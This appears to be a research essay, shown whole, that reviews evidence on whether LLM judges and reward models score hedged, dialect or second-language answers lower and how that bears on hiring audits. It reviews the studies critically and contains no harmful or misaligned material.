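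No penalty for hedging appears among the 17 candidates, even though Fein and colleagues found a drop of 27 points in the same model. The search may have missed it because it covered particular topics and started from features that varied in the sampled responses. The method also counts a preference as a bias only if the judge, Claude, disagrees with it, so it would discard a preference for unhedged answers if Claude shared it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human preferences for a similar check and keeps a candidate only where the reward model and the human disagree, so it could miss the same bias if annotators also mark down hedges.

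### Would a person lose points?

These experiments tested replies written by chatbots or in a chatbot's style, so they don't show whether reward models penalise people's hedges. To test that, researchers could take interview transcripts in which people hedged, remove the hedges, and have a reward model score both versions as replies to the interviewer's question.

An employer ranking candidates would probably use an LLM judge rather than a reward model, but the judge is often a chatbot that developers trained with rewards. Training that stops a model from hedging might also make it mark down hedges in other people's answers, or it might only change how the model writes. Researchers could test this by having the same model grade pairs of interview answers that differ only in hedging, both before and after that training.

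## Do automated evaluators mark down dialect and second-language writing?

Language models make more negative judgments about people who write in African American English than about people who express the same meaning in Standard American English. They also give second-language writers lower ratings, though some of that difference may reflect how clear the writing is. The evidence on how reward models treat dialect is less certain, because the two main studies measured different things.

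A job candidate can learn to leave out "I think" fairly quickly, but a dialect is harder to change because it affects grammar, vocabulary and spelling. African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak, follows consistent rules. In "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", "be" marks something that happens repeatedly. Standard American English has no verb form for this and would use "am".

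### What models associate with a speaker

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched-guise method to language models. They put a text into a sentence such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Then they did the same with the text in the other variety. For a word $x$, the comparison across matched pairs is:

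$$q(x) = \text{average of } \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{African American English version})}{P(x \mid \text{Standard American English version})}$$

If $q$ is 0, dialect makes no difference. If $q$ is 0.1, the word is about 11% more likely after the African American English version. The method can detect differences too small to change what the model writes. This makes it useful for finding prejudice, but it also makes it hard to say how many points anyone would lose.

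The matched texts were 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, that asked Americans to describe ethnic groups. The early models GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated African American English most strongly with words including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Across all the models, the associations agreed best with what people had said about African Americans in 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes in the models' responses to dialect covert, and those in their direct descriptions of African Americans overt.

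The models also associated African American English less with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist and professor, and more with jobs such as cook and guard. In imaginary trials, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1% of those who spoke Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the time for speakers of Standard American English.

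The only evidence in these trials was a tweet, which left the model little to rely on but the dialect, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a model would do with a real case file. Some of the difference may also come from content, because the published figures combine the matched pairs with a second set of tweets that weren't translations of each other. Hofmann and colleagues found consistent results in both sets, so content probably isn't the main cause. They also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialect or unusual spelling couldn't explain the stereotypes.

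Larger models had stronger covert stereotypes, even though they processed African American English better. The evidence on training with human feedback is more limited, since it compares only GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. Overt stereotypes were much more favourable in GPT-3.5, but covert ones didn't weaken, and their slight increase could easily be chance ($p = 0.3$).

### Newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, but much newer ones show the same pattern. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes/no questions about short texts in both varieties. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English:

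| Question | Average change (percentage points) | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |

The first row isn't very informative, because "professional tone" describes style, and many people would define it as something close to Standard American English. The hireability result is more worrying, since the model had the same facts about the person in both cases.

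These numbers are probably higher than they would be for real candidates. Törnberg made the texts by systematically applying features from a list, including spellings such as "gon'" and a final "-in'". Many speakers of African American English would avoid these spellings in a job application, just as other people avoid "gonna". Whether the spellings appear in the transcript of a recorded interview depends on the person or software that transcribes it. The sample was also small, with only 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages.

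Törnberg also tested names by putting either a typically Black or a typically white first name into the same biography. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable, by 3.1 points on average. An employer who checked for racial bias only by swapping names would therefore conclude that Black candidates had a small advantage.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, came closer to the way an LLM judge works. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the Standard American English version did better on nearly every trait, but the effects were mostly small to moderate. The difference was largest for traits related to language itself. For "articulation", $d$ was between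 0.59 and 0.69, while for "determination" it was below 0.2. (Here $d$ is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences.)

The differences grew when the models received both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average $d$ rose by about 52%, and every trait except determination showed a large effect. Kondapally and colleagues argue that this matters for hiring because employers often use models to rank candidates.

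I think that conclusion is a bit too strong. When a judge rates two tweets with the same meaning, they differ only in dialect. Two real candidates say different things, so the judge has other reasons to prefer one of them. The increase also wasn't consistent across the other Llama versions tested. Still, pairwise comparison probably makes dialect count for more when two answers are about equally good.

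Labelling the tweet's dialect also increased the bias of two of the three models in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test. Hofmann and colleagues found that overt stereotypes were positive, but the results may differ because they asked about African Americans rather than a dialect. Training a model to describe a racial group positively might not affect how it rates a dialect.

### Do reward models prefer Standard American English?

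*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. It used the 1,843 examples in RewardBench that weren't programming questions, each a prompt with a better and a worse reply. Software converted the prompts and replies into African American English by applying ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules.

All 17 reward models scored the better reply above the worse one less often after the text was converted from Standard American English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For example, one model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in Standard American English, but preferred a reply that gave the number when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

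This drop means that the scores are less reliable for African American English, which could raise or lower any particular person's score. It isn't a style penalty, because both replies were in the same dialect. The models may partly fail to understand the text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) had language models solve reasoning problems in both varieties, and their accuracy was about 3.1 points lower in African American English. Translating the problems into other languages or adding random typing errors lowered accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.2 points.

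Mire and colleagues then compared the scores that each reward model gave to the two versions of the same text, which does measure a style penalty. They used the converted replies and also 2,365 pairs that people had written, mostly tweets in African American English with a human translation. The results were very different:

| Texts | Models that prefer Standard American English | Models that prefer African American English | No significant preference | Range of $d$ |
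|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted by software | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Written by people | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

(A positive $d$ means that the model prefers Standard American English.)

For the human-written texts, the average $d$ across the 17 models is about −0.07, a tiny preference for African American English. According to the paper's abstract, reward models frequently give higher scores to texts closer to Standard American English, but this result depends heavily on the software.

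Both sets of texts are questionable. African American English speakers who checked the pronunciation rules rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. One converted reply has "uploat" for "upload", which looks more like a typing error than a dialect. The reward models might therefore be penalising damaged text rather than dialect. A control with the same number of random misspellings would help to separate these effects, but Mire and colleagues don't report one.

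The human-written texts are more natural, but they had no prompt, and reward models normally score replies to a prompt. Tweets also differ from the chatbot replies these models learned to score. Perhaps some models preferred the original tweets because the translations were flatter. Mire and colleagues put more weight on the converted texts because they have the right format. For a question about real speakers, I'd put at least as much weight on the texts people wrote, so the size and even the direction of the penalty remain uncertain.

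The third experiment tested whether the models favour replies in the user's dialect. All 17 gave higher scores to replies in Standard American English when the prompt was in that variety, and still did so when it was in African American English, with $d$ between 0.34 and 0.85 in the second case. Training a chatbot on these scores would therefore push it towards Standard American English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

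*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a similar tendency in language models themselves. After the sentence "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Overall, all six gave higher probabilities to the standard variety. This is a problem if someone asks a model to continue or edit their writing. It's less clearly a problem in a chatbot's replies, since some people don't want a chatbot to imitate their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used the standard variety.

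### Why a second study of reward models found something different

Yang tested ten other reward models and found much smaller and less consistent effects. Eight showed a statistically significant difference between dialects, but the direction changed with the task. The models gave higher scores with Standard American English on algorithm problems (by 0.43 on average) and with African American English on logic (0.08) and planning (0.14) problems. For mathematics, the average difference was close to zero. No effect was larger than $|d| = 0.25$.

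These results don't contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because Yang varied the dialect of the *question* and kept the answer the same. For a question $x$ and its correct answer $y$, the difference is:

$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{standard}}, y) - r(x_{\text{dialect}}, y)$$

In an interview, the employer writes the question and the candidate gives the answer, so this isn't the penalty a candidate would face. The comparison by Mire and colleagues is much closer to it because the text being scored changes.

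A more basic problem with interpreting $\Delta r$ is that the two versions of the question are different prompts, and a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. For these models, some or all of the difference that Yang measured could come from those constants, which might explain why the direction varies so much. The constants also wouldn't affect a chatbot trained on the scores, because that training depends on how possible replies to the same question compare.

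Yang also tested individual word fragments as answers to the question about "the greatest thing ever" that Christian and colleagues had used to study reward models' values. Fragments that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than fragments that appeared only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This counts against the idea that reward models give dialect vocabulary lower scores in every context. But the fragments don't match in meaning, and none of them is a sensible answer to the question, so the difference in scores could have little to do with dialect.

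### Nigerian and Indian English

Most of this research is about the United States, but far more people speak other kinds of English that an employer's software might have to process. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended Hofmann and colleagues' method to Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken vernacular, and Nigerian Standard English, the variety that schools and institutions use. They asked ten models to describe the writer of each text as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured $q$ for positive adjectives such as "reliable" and negative ones such as "shady".

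A penalty could take the form of more negative adjectives or fewer positive ones. Subtracting the average $q$ for positive adjectives from the average for negative adjectives gives a rough net penalty compared with Standard American English:

| Setting | African American English | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Neighbour | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
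| Roommate | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

These figures cast doubt on Abdullah and Orji's description of Nigerian Pidgin as the most severely penalised variety. Some negative words, such as "corrupt" and "lazy", did become much more likely after Pidgin, but positive adjectives became more likely too. In the roommate setting, "loud" and "quiet" increased by almost the same amount, and for tenants, "reliable" increased by more than "unreliable". When two opposite words both become more likely, the increases are little evidence of a judgement about the speaker.

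Abdullah and Orji also report that the models favoured Nigerian Standard English for tenants but penalised it for neighbours and roommates. This seems to be a mistake. They averaged $q$ over all the adjectives without reversing the sign for negative ones, so when a model was less likely to call a speaker dangerous, that counted against the speaker. With the signs corrected, the models favoured Nigerian Standard English by about the same amount in all three settings.

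Even the corrected figures may be weak evidence about Nigerians. A language model produced the Nigerian texts, and although two native speakers checked them, the Nigerian Standard English versions may simply be more polished than the tweets they came from. The models predicted these versions more easily than the Standard American English ones. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety was to predict and how many negative adjectives it received, but they had only four varieties. The effects were also small, only modestly larger than the differences the researchers got by replacing the text with a trivial preference, such as liking red instead of blue.

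*Invisible Filters* (2025) used real interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom. LLMs scored the British transcripts more than 0.4 points higher for hireability, even after the researchers controlled for features such as sentence length. This is closer to automated hiring than any of the experiments with tweets, but the British and Indian candidates gave different answers, so the transcripts aren't matched pairs. Even with the controls, the gap could come from Indian English, from cultural differences in how people present themselves, or from the quality of the answers.

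The same study found that longer sentences were associated with lower scores. If Indian candidates tend to use longer and more formal sentences, as the researchers suggest, a judge that penalizes long sentences would give them lower scores even if it did not penalize Indian English itself.

### Emails by learners of Japanese

The clearest comparison of people and LLM judges on second-language writing is *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), by Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara. It used emails in which learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter, asked for more time or declined a request. Native speakers had rewritten each email, keeping its content the same. Each of 1,536 Japanese people rated one email from 1 to 5 for the writer's fluency, status (such as competence) and solidarity (such as approachability). Six LLM judges rated 145 pairs of original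 and rewritten emails.

People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status and 0.49 lower for solidarity. The fluency ratings included whether the writer was clear and precise. An email that a native speaker has rewritten probably is clearer, so the fluency gap is partly accurate, and whether fluency should count depends on what the score is for. It's harder to justify rating someone as less intelligent or less considerate because of their grammar.

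All six judges also rated the learners lower on all three qualities. GPT-5.4's rating gap was close to the human raters' on fluency, at 0.95, and slightly larger than theirs on status, at 0.62. On solidarity, every judge showed a smaller gap than the human raters did. The largest was 0.38, from PLaMo Prime 2.1, a model specialised in Japanese, while GPT-5.4's was only about 0.2. Software might therefore mark a learner down almost as much as a person would for competence, but less for friendliness.

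Orita and colleagues suggest that models judge what they can see in the text, whereas people also react to the writer as an outsider. This is plausible, but a native speaker who rewrites a request in Japanese may correct its level of politeness, and Japanese readers may be more sensitive to this than the models are. In that case the human raters would be responding to the text too.

The judges' ratings also varied significantly with the learners' first language (English, Chinese, French, Korean or Spanish) in 17 of 18 tests, while the human ratings didn't vary significantly on any of the three scales. Orita and colleagues conclude that people marked all the learners down alike. But the human data may be too noisy to show a difference, since only four or five people rated each email, and one of the three results narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.055$). Each judge gave one rating per email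 with no random variation, which makes small differences much easier to detect.

The judges' written explanations mentioned grammar and other language features more often for the learners' emails. The explanations mentioned competence in at most 11% of cases, although the competence ratings clearly differed. A manager who read only the explanations would probably think the judge was commenting on the language, not the person's ability.

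### Learners' essays

Studies of essay scoring use much larger samples, but no matched pairs. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained Google's Gemma 3 on 480 scored essays. The model then graded 12,100 others from the TOEFL, an English test for applicants to English-speaking universities. There were 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. Human examiners had already sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands.

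Among essays that examiners had placed in the same band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale from 0 to 5, the European group's average lead was largest among medium essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones. This could change a writer's result, since the model moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

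The model scored essays by Korean speakers below the average for their band and essays by Spanish speakers above it. The amount of training data for each language doesn't explain the difference, since the 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers.

Gayed gives two explanations that could both be partly right. The model may be reacting to features of writing that come from a first language and shouldn't affect the score. Or the European essays may really be better than the East Asian ones in the same band, because each band covers a wide range of scores, such as 2.5 to 3.5 for the medium band.

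The published figures lend some support to the second explanation. If a group writes better on the whole, its medium essays will tend to be near the top of the medium band. The groups that the model scored highest for their band should then be the ones with the most essays in the high band, and this is almost exactly what happened:

| First language | Essays in the high band | Model's score compared with the band average (standard deviations) |
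|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.96. Hindi and Telugu are both Indian languages, but the model scored Hindi speakers well above their band average and Telugu speakers slightly below it, as their results from the human examiners would suggest. These scores show no sign of a general penalty for Indian writers.

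But real differences within the bands probably don't explain the whole gap. If the scores in each region follow a bell curve, the share of essays in each band implies that the European group's medium essays should average only about 0.1 points more than the East Asian group's, compared with the 0.33 that Gayed found. The expected gap would be larger if the examiners made mistakes, because a medium essay from a stronger group is more likely to be a better essay that was scored too low. This rough estimate is compatible with a bias of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 points but doesn't prove one. The examiners' original scores would settle much of this, but the public dataset includes only the bands.

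*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested whether a model treats writers differently when it can tell that English isn't their first language. The model's scoring errors were larger for non-native writers than for native writers, but only when it had correctly guessed the writers' language background. This might be because recognising a non-native writer affects the score, or because essays with the most obvious signs of a second language are harder to grade. Larger errors aren't necessarily lower scores, so this result doesn't show a penalty.

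### Answers in different languages

If evaluators prefer text that resembles the English they were trained on, they might also prefer English to other languages. Two studies from 2026 tested this and got different results.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, a right and a wrong answer to the same question. One answer was in English and the other was in one of 14 other languages. Most of the judges favoured the English answer, particularly when the question was also in English. This may be because judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text the model can easily predict. But in an analysis of one judge, perplexity was only moderately related to its preferences, and the judge still favoured English when perplexity was equal.

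*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no systematic preference for English. Four judges compared good English answers with their Chinese translations and declared a tie between 82% and 98% of the time. When they chose one, they chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most uneven, preferring the Chinese version in 15.0% of comparisons and the English one in 2.6%.

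Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Yin tested only Chinese, which is common in training data, while the other study included languages such as Yoruba and Swahili that models handle much less well. A judge that processes Yoruba poorly may choose the English answer because it can't identify the correct one. Yin's judges could also declare a tie, so they didn't have to pick a winner based on a slight preference.

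Yin also translated whole comparisons, including the question and both answers, into Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English. This changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts, and all four judges were most accurate in English. The judges were also unstable without translation. Swapping the order of two English answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, almost as many as the 14.2% that changed when everything was in Chinese.

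## When is a lower score for style justified?

An evaluator may be right to mark down hesitant speech in applicants for emergency dispatcher jobs but wrong to do so in applicants for database engineering jobs. Whether the penalty is justified depends on what the score should measure, and often on whether the style is a sign of the speaker's ability.

### The case for a penalty

A hedge can be useful information. If an engineer is only 70% sure that a missing index is slowing down a page, "I think it's the index" should make a manager more reluctant to take the database offline. An evaluator that can't check the diagnosis has some reason to give less credit to an answer that its author doubts.

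A lower score for style may also be justified when a job consists largely of talking. An emergency dispatcher who tells a caller to "maybe sort of press on the wound" is doing the job badly, and a test for dispatchers should probably give that instruction a lower score.

A style penalty can also be defended in reward models, because developers train them to predict people's choices. If people really do prefer plain answers, a model that ignored that preference would be less accurate. On this view, objections to the penalty should be directed at people's preferences rather than at the model.

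These arguments justify less than they seem to. If candidates learn that they lose points for hedging, they will stop, and the evaluator will lose the information that justified the penalty. Misplaced confidence can also do lasting harm. In one version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, the AI system gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, then went back to hedging only when it was wrong. Participants' scores stayed lower in the later rounds.

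Reward models seem to penalise hedges much more than annotators do, which is a problem for the argument about preferences. Besides, developers predict people's choices only as a way to make chatbots helpful and honest.

### The case against

A hedge can soften a remark for the listener's sake, as Holmes argued, without expressing doubt. A junior engineer who is certain that an index is missing may still say "I think we might need an index here" to the senior colleague who designed the table. Núñez and colleagues raise the possibility that such forms help lawyers communicate and persuade, in which case lawyers of any gender might want to adopt them.

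Agreement with human raters doesn't make a score accurate either, because the raters may share a mistake. In *The Gender Gap in Confidence*, Exley and Nielsen (2024) gave people a ten-question maths and science test and asked them how they had done. In a sample where women and men performed equally well, 80% of the women and 56% of the men thought they had performed poorly. Other participants then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen woman or man had performed poorly. Their estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher for women before these participants learned about the self-assessments and 10.5 points higher afterwards, while the true difference was 1.7 points.

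These evaluators expected women to underrate themselves but didn't adjust for it. Asking them to think about overconfidence and underconfidence beforehand made no difference, but showing them the estimate implied by their own beliefs helped. People with hiring experience made the same error. The error was about as large when evaluators knew the groups only as "group 1" and "group 2", so it doesn't require hostility towards women.

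The evaluators saw statistics about self-assessments, not hedged answers, so the experiment doesn't measure a style penalty. But a language model trained on ratings like theirs could learn the same error. Women may not be the only ones affected. *The (Unexpected) Gender Minority Gap in Confidence* (Aksoy, Exley and Kessler, 2024) found an equally large confidence gap between men and people who perform as well as they do but identify as neither men nor women.

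### Construct-irrelevant variance

Test theory has a name for the part of a score that comes from something the test isn't meant to measure: *construct-irrelevant variance*. The "construct" is the quality that the test's designers want to measure, such as knowledge of history. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes this variance as one of two major threats to the meaning of a score. Roughly:

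$$\text{score} = \text{construct} + \text{stable irrelevant influences} + \text{chance}$$

Asking more questions tends to cancel out chance errors but not stable influences on scores. If a history test uses difficult English, people who read English poorly will get scores that understate their knowledge of history, however many questions they answer. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty and considers it a major source of bias. The opposite effect, construct-irrelevant easiness, might benefit an interview candidate who sounds assertive about everything.

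The other major threat is construct underrepresentation, where a test fails to measure something it should. A test for dispatchers that ignored how clearly they speak would have this problem, so removing style from a score entirely doesn't automatically make it fairer.

Messick allows an exception when a score is only meant to predict performance in a job that requires reading as well as knowledge. The test's reading difficulty is then relevant to the prediction, though the score still shouldn't be called a measure of knowledge. He also concedes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant to a broader test of what US maths teachers call "mathematical power".

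Consider a factual answer with "I'm not sure". If the question asks for the first prime number above 50, "I'm not sure, but 53" is correct, and taking off a point for the first three words adds nothing to a measure of what the person knows about primes. The hedge becomes relevant if the test also measures how well people know the limits of their knowledge. But that would call for a different scoring rule, such as:

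$$\text{score} = 1-(o-p)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the person gives to their answer, and $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Compared with claiming certainty, saying "70%" scores 0.09 points lower when the answer is right and 0.51 points higher when it's wrong. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 0.79 points for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty. A flat penalty for hedging takes away points whether the answer is right or wrong, so it rewards people for overstating their certainty.

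The choice of rule can affect how groups compare. In *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) measured intelligence using a method that accounts for people's confidence and pays them for truthful responses. Women scored higher than men, contrary to earlier research.

An interview answer with "I think" is harder to score because interviewers assess several qualities at once. The hedge shouldn't affect the mark for problem solving. It could in principle lower the mark for communication, though a single "I think" hardly makes a sentence unclear.

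An employer might reply that the score only has to predict who will do well in the job. That is Messick's exception, and it needs evidence about how candidates who hedged later performed. But if performance is measured by a supervisor's rating, and the supervisor also thinks less of people who hedge, the penalty could predict the rating without predicting the quality of their work.

The clearest of these cases is a correct maths solution in dialect. A student who writes "It don't matter which side you add first, you still get 12" has explained the point correctly. A lower mark would be construct-irrelevant even in a test that includes communication, because the sentence communicates the idea clearly. Unlike a hedge, the grammar doesn't indicate how sure the student is. If a marker misunderstands an unfamiliar dialect, that is the marker's limitation. An English composition test could more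 reasonably require Standard American English, if the instructions said so.

### Do hedges predict whether people are right?

The best evidence that hedged statements are less likely to be correct comes from research on eyewitnesses. In *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019) showed 22 psychology students a one-minute film of a staged stabbing, interviewed them and checked the details they reported against the film. Each hedge in a statement lowered the odds that it was correct by about 47%. If statements without a hedge are right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), those with one hedge would be right about 68% of the time.

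Some of this information overlaps with other clues. Once the researchers allowed for long pauses, filler words and the witness's own confidence rating, each hedge lowered the odds by about 30%. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, found almost the same figure, 29%, in a similar experiment with 56 people and 5,918 statements. This is a difference in odds, although they describe a statement without a hedge as 29% more likely to be correct. In the example above, the probability would fall from 80% to 74%. Hedges also predicted mistakes when the witnesses came back two weeks later.

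Sounds like "uh" are a much worse clue to mistakes than hedges are. In the larger study, they were slightly more common in correct statements, while earlier studies had found the opposite or no clear difference. A judge that treats hedges and hesitations alike therefore mixes a useful clue with a doubtful one. Pauses of more than two seconds did predict mistakes, and *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners* (2025) found shorter pauses and faster speech in correct statements, but written transcripts usually don't record pauses or speed. Body language probably won't help much in software that scores video, since it didn't predict accuracy in *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments* (2025).

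These results probably apply to interview questions about facts or past projects, since those also test memory. The results are less relevant to questions like "What is your greatest strength?"

A bigger problem with using these studies to defend a penalty is that their analyses allowed for differences in accuracy between witnesses, so they mostly show which of a person's statements to doubt. An interview score compares people with each other, and the analyses don't show that people who hedge a lot are wrong more often than people who don't. Someone who says "I think" before every detail may have an excellent memory, even though the phrase doesn't help listeners pick out the wrong details.

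### Do they predict it equally well for everyone?

Neither of these studies reports separate results for women and men or for different cultures. A hedge could be a good clue on average and still mislead listeners about one group. Hedging might distinguish right answers from wrong ones better in one group than in another. It might also distinguish them equally well in both, while one group hedges more even when it's just as accurate. For a penalty to be equally accurate for everyone, answers with the same amount of hedging should be equally likely to be right:

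$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedging},\text{group A}) = P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedging},\text{group B})$$

The closest tests use other signs of doubt. *Gender in Jeopardy!* (Linneman, 2013) examined rising, questioning intonation in 5,500 answers on a US quiz show. Men used it for 27% of their correct answers and 57% of their incorrect ones. Women used it for 48% of their correct answers and, according to *What Can Jeopardy Tell Us About Uptalk?* (Gross, 2014), 76% of their incorrect ones. If each group got 80% of its answers right, women's answers with rising intonation would be right 72% of the time and men's 65%. A scorer that deducted a point for the intonation would penalize almost half of the women's correct answers and about a quarter of the men's.

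Men used rising intonation less when they were doing well, while women used it more. However, a quiz show that requires contestants to phrase answers as questions is an odd place to study this. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Gross interviewed, points out that people also use rising intonation when they order several items, perhaps to check that the listener is following.

A quiz app for medical students gives a cleaner comparison because users had to rate their confidence before answering each question. HealthDay's *Confidence Gap Between Male and Female Med Students* reports results for 617 men and 404 women. Women got 61.4% of answers right and men 60.3%, but women chose "I'm sure" less often (39.5% against 44.0%). According to HospiMedica's *Overconfidence Leads to Less Medical Diagnostic Accuracy*, "I'm sure" answers were right 80.5% of the time for women and 78.3% for men, while "Feeling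 lucky" answers were right 53.5% of the time for women and 49.8% for men.

The ratings therefore distinguished good answers from bad ones about equally well for both sexes. But women were slightly more accurate at each of these levels of confidence, so giving points for confidence would slightly underrate them. This doesn't mean women are too cautious. In an experiment by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, participants greatly overestimated their own ability, and women's estimates were more accurate than men's.

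For second-language speakers, the best evidence is an experiment by Raver, Lindholm and colleagues (2023), in *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews*. They randomly assigned 121 people in Sweden to describe a filmed stabbing in Swedish (their native language) or English, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed in how well they remembered it. Of the details that witnesses rated for confidence, 68% were correct in Swedish and 70% in English, but average confidence was 87.1% in Swedish and 83.5% in English. Witnesses were more confident in correct details than in incorrect ones, and the size of that difference didn't vary significantly by language.

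Raver and colleagues then had 202 native Swedish speakers each watch one of the interviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the witnesses' credibility 4.85 in Swedish and 4.51 in English. The difference was barely significant ($p = 0.047$), and English was a second language for the raters too. The witnesses spoke English fairly well, so the gap could be larger for people who speak it less fluently. Because everyone in the experiment lived in Sweden, the results provide little evidence about differences between cultures.

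### What a defender of the penalty would have to show

A convincing defence would need evidence for each of these points:

- **The style is relevant to what the score should measure.** Eyewitness research supports this for hedges in statements of fact, but not for "uh". For job interviews, researchers would have to follow candidates into the job, which the experiments on LLM judges didn't do.
- **The style adds something that the evaluator can't learn from the content.** A judge with a reference answer learns nothing about correctness from "I'm not sure", yet some judges in EMBER still rejected correct answers because of it. Whether hedges add useful information to a full interview answer remains untested.
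- **The style means the same thing in different groups.** Tests with intonation and confidence ratings suggest that it often doesn't, though some of the differences are small. The equivalent test for hedges would need answers of known correctness from speakers of different genders, cultures and first languages.
- **The deduction is the right size.** Suppose a right answer earns 5 and a wrong one earns 1. A fall from 80% to 68% in the chance of being right would then justify a deduction of about half a point, if the judge couldn't assess the content at all. The average penalty in the simulated interviews was 0.67 points, and those judges could read the content.
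- **The style remains informative once people know about the penalty.** The eyewitnesses had no reason to hide their doubts, but job candidates do. Testing this would mean telling some candidates about the penalty and checking whether their hedges still predicted mistakes.

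## How large is the gap between groups, and would legally required audits show it?

A penalty for hedging probably lowers women's scores only slightly more than men's, because women and men hedge at similar rates. A penalty for dialect can create a much larger gap. The audits that New York City requires would probably miss the gap from hedging and could miss the one from dialect. California, Colorado and the European Union also regulate automated hiring, but they don't limit how much groups' scores may differ.

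### From a penalty to a gap

The size of a group gap depends on how much the evaluator takes off for a style and on how much more one group uses that style. With both measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{group gap} = b \times d$$

Here $b$ is the drop in score when a speaker hedges one standard deviation more, and $d$ is the difference between the groups' average hedging.

Suppose $b$ is 0.3. This is an assumption, because the experiments on LLM judges compared hedged answers with plain ones and didn't measure how scores change across the normal range of speakers. Leaper and Robnett found a $d$ of 0.23 for tentative language, so the gap between women and men would be 0.3 × 0.23, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

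Now suppose an employer interviews everyone above a cutoff that 10% of men reach. On a bell curve, that cutoff lies 1.28 standard deviations above the men's average. It lies 1.35 above the women's average, so 8.8% of women reach it. An *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{8.8\%}{10\%} = 0.88$$

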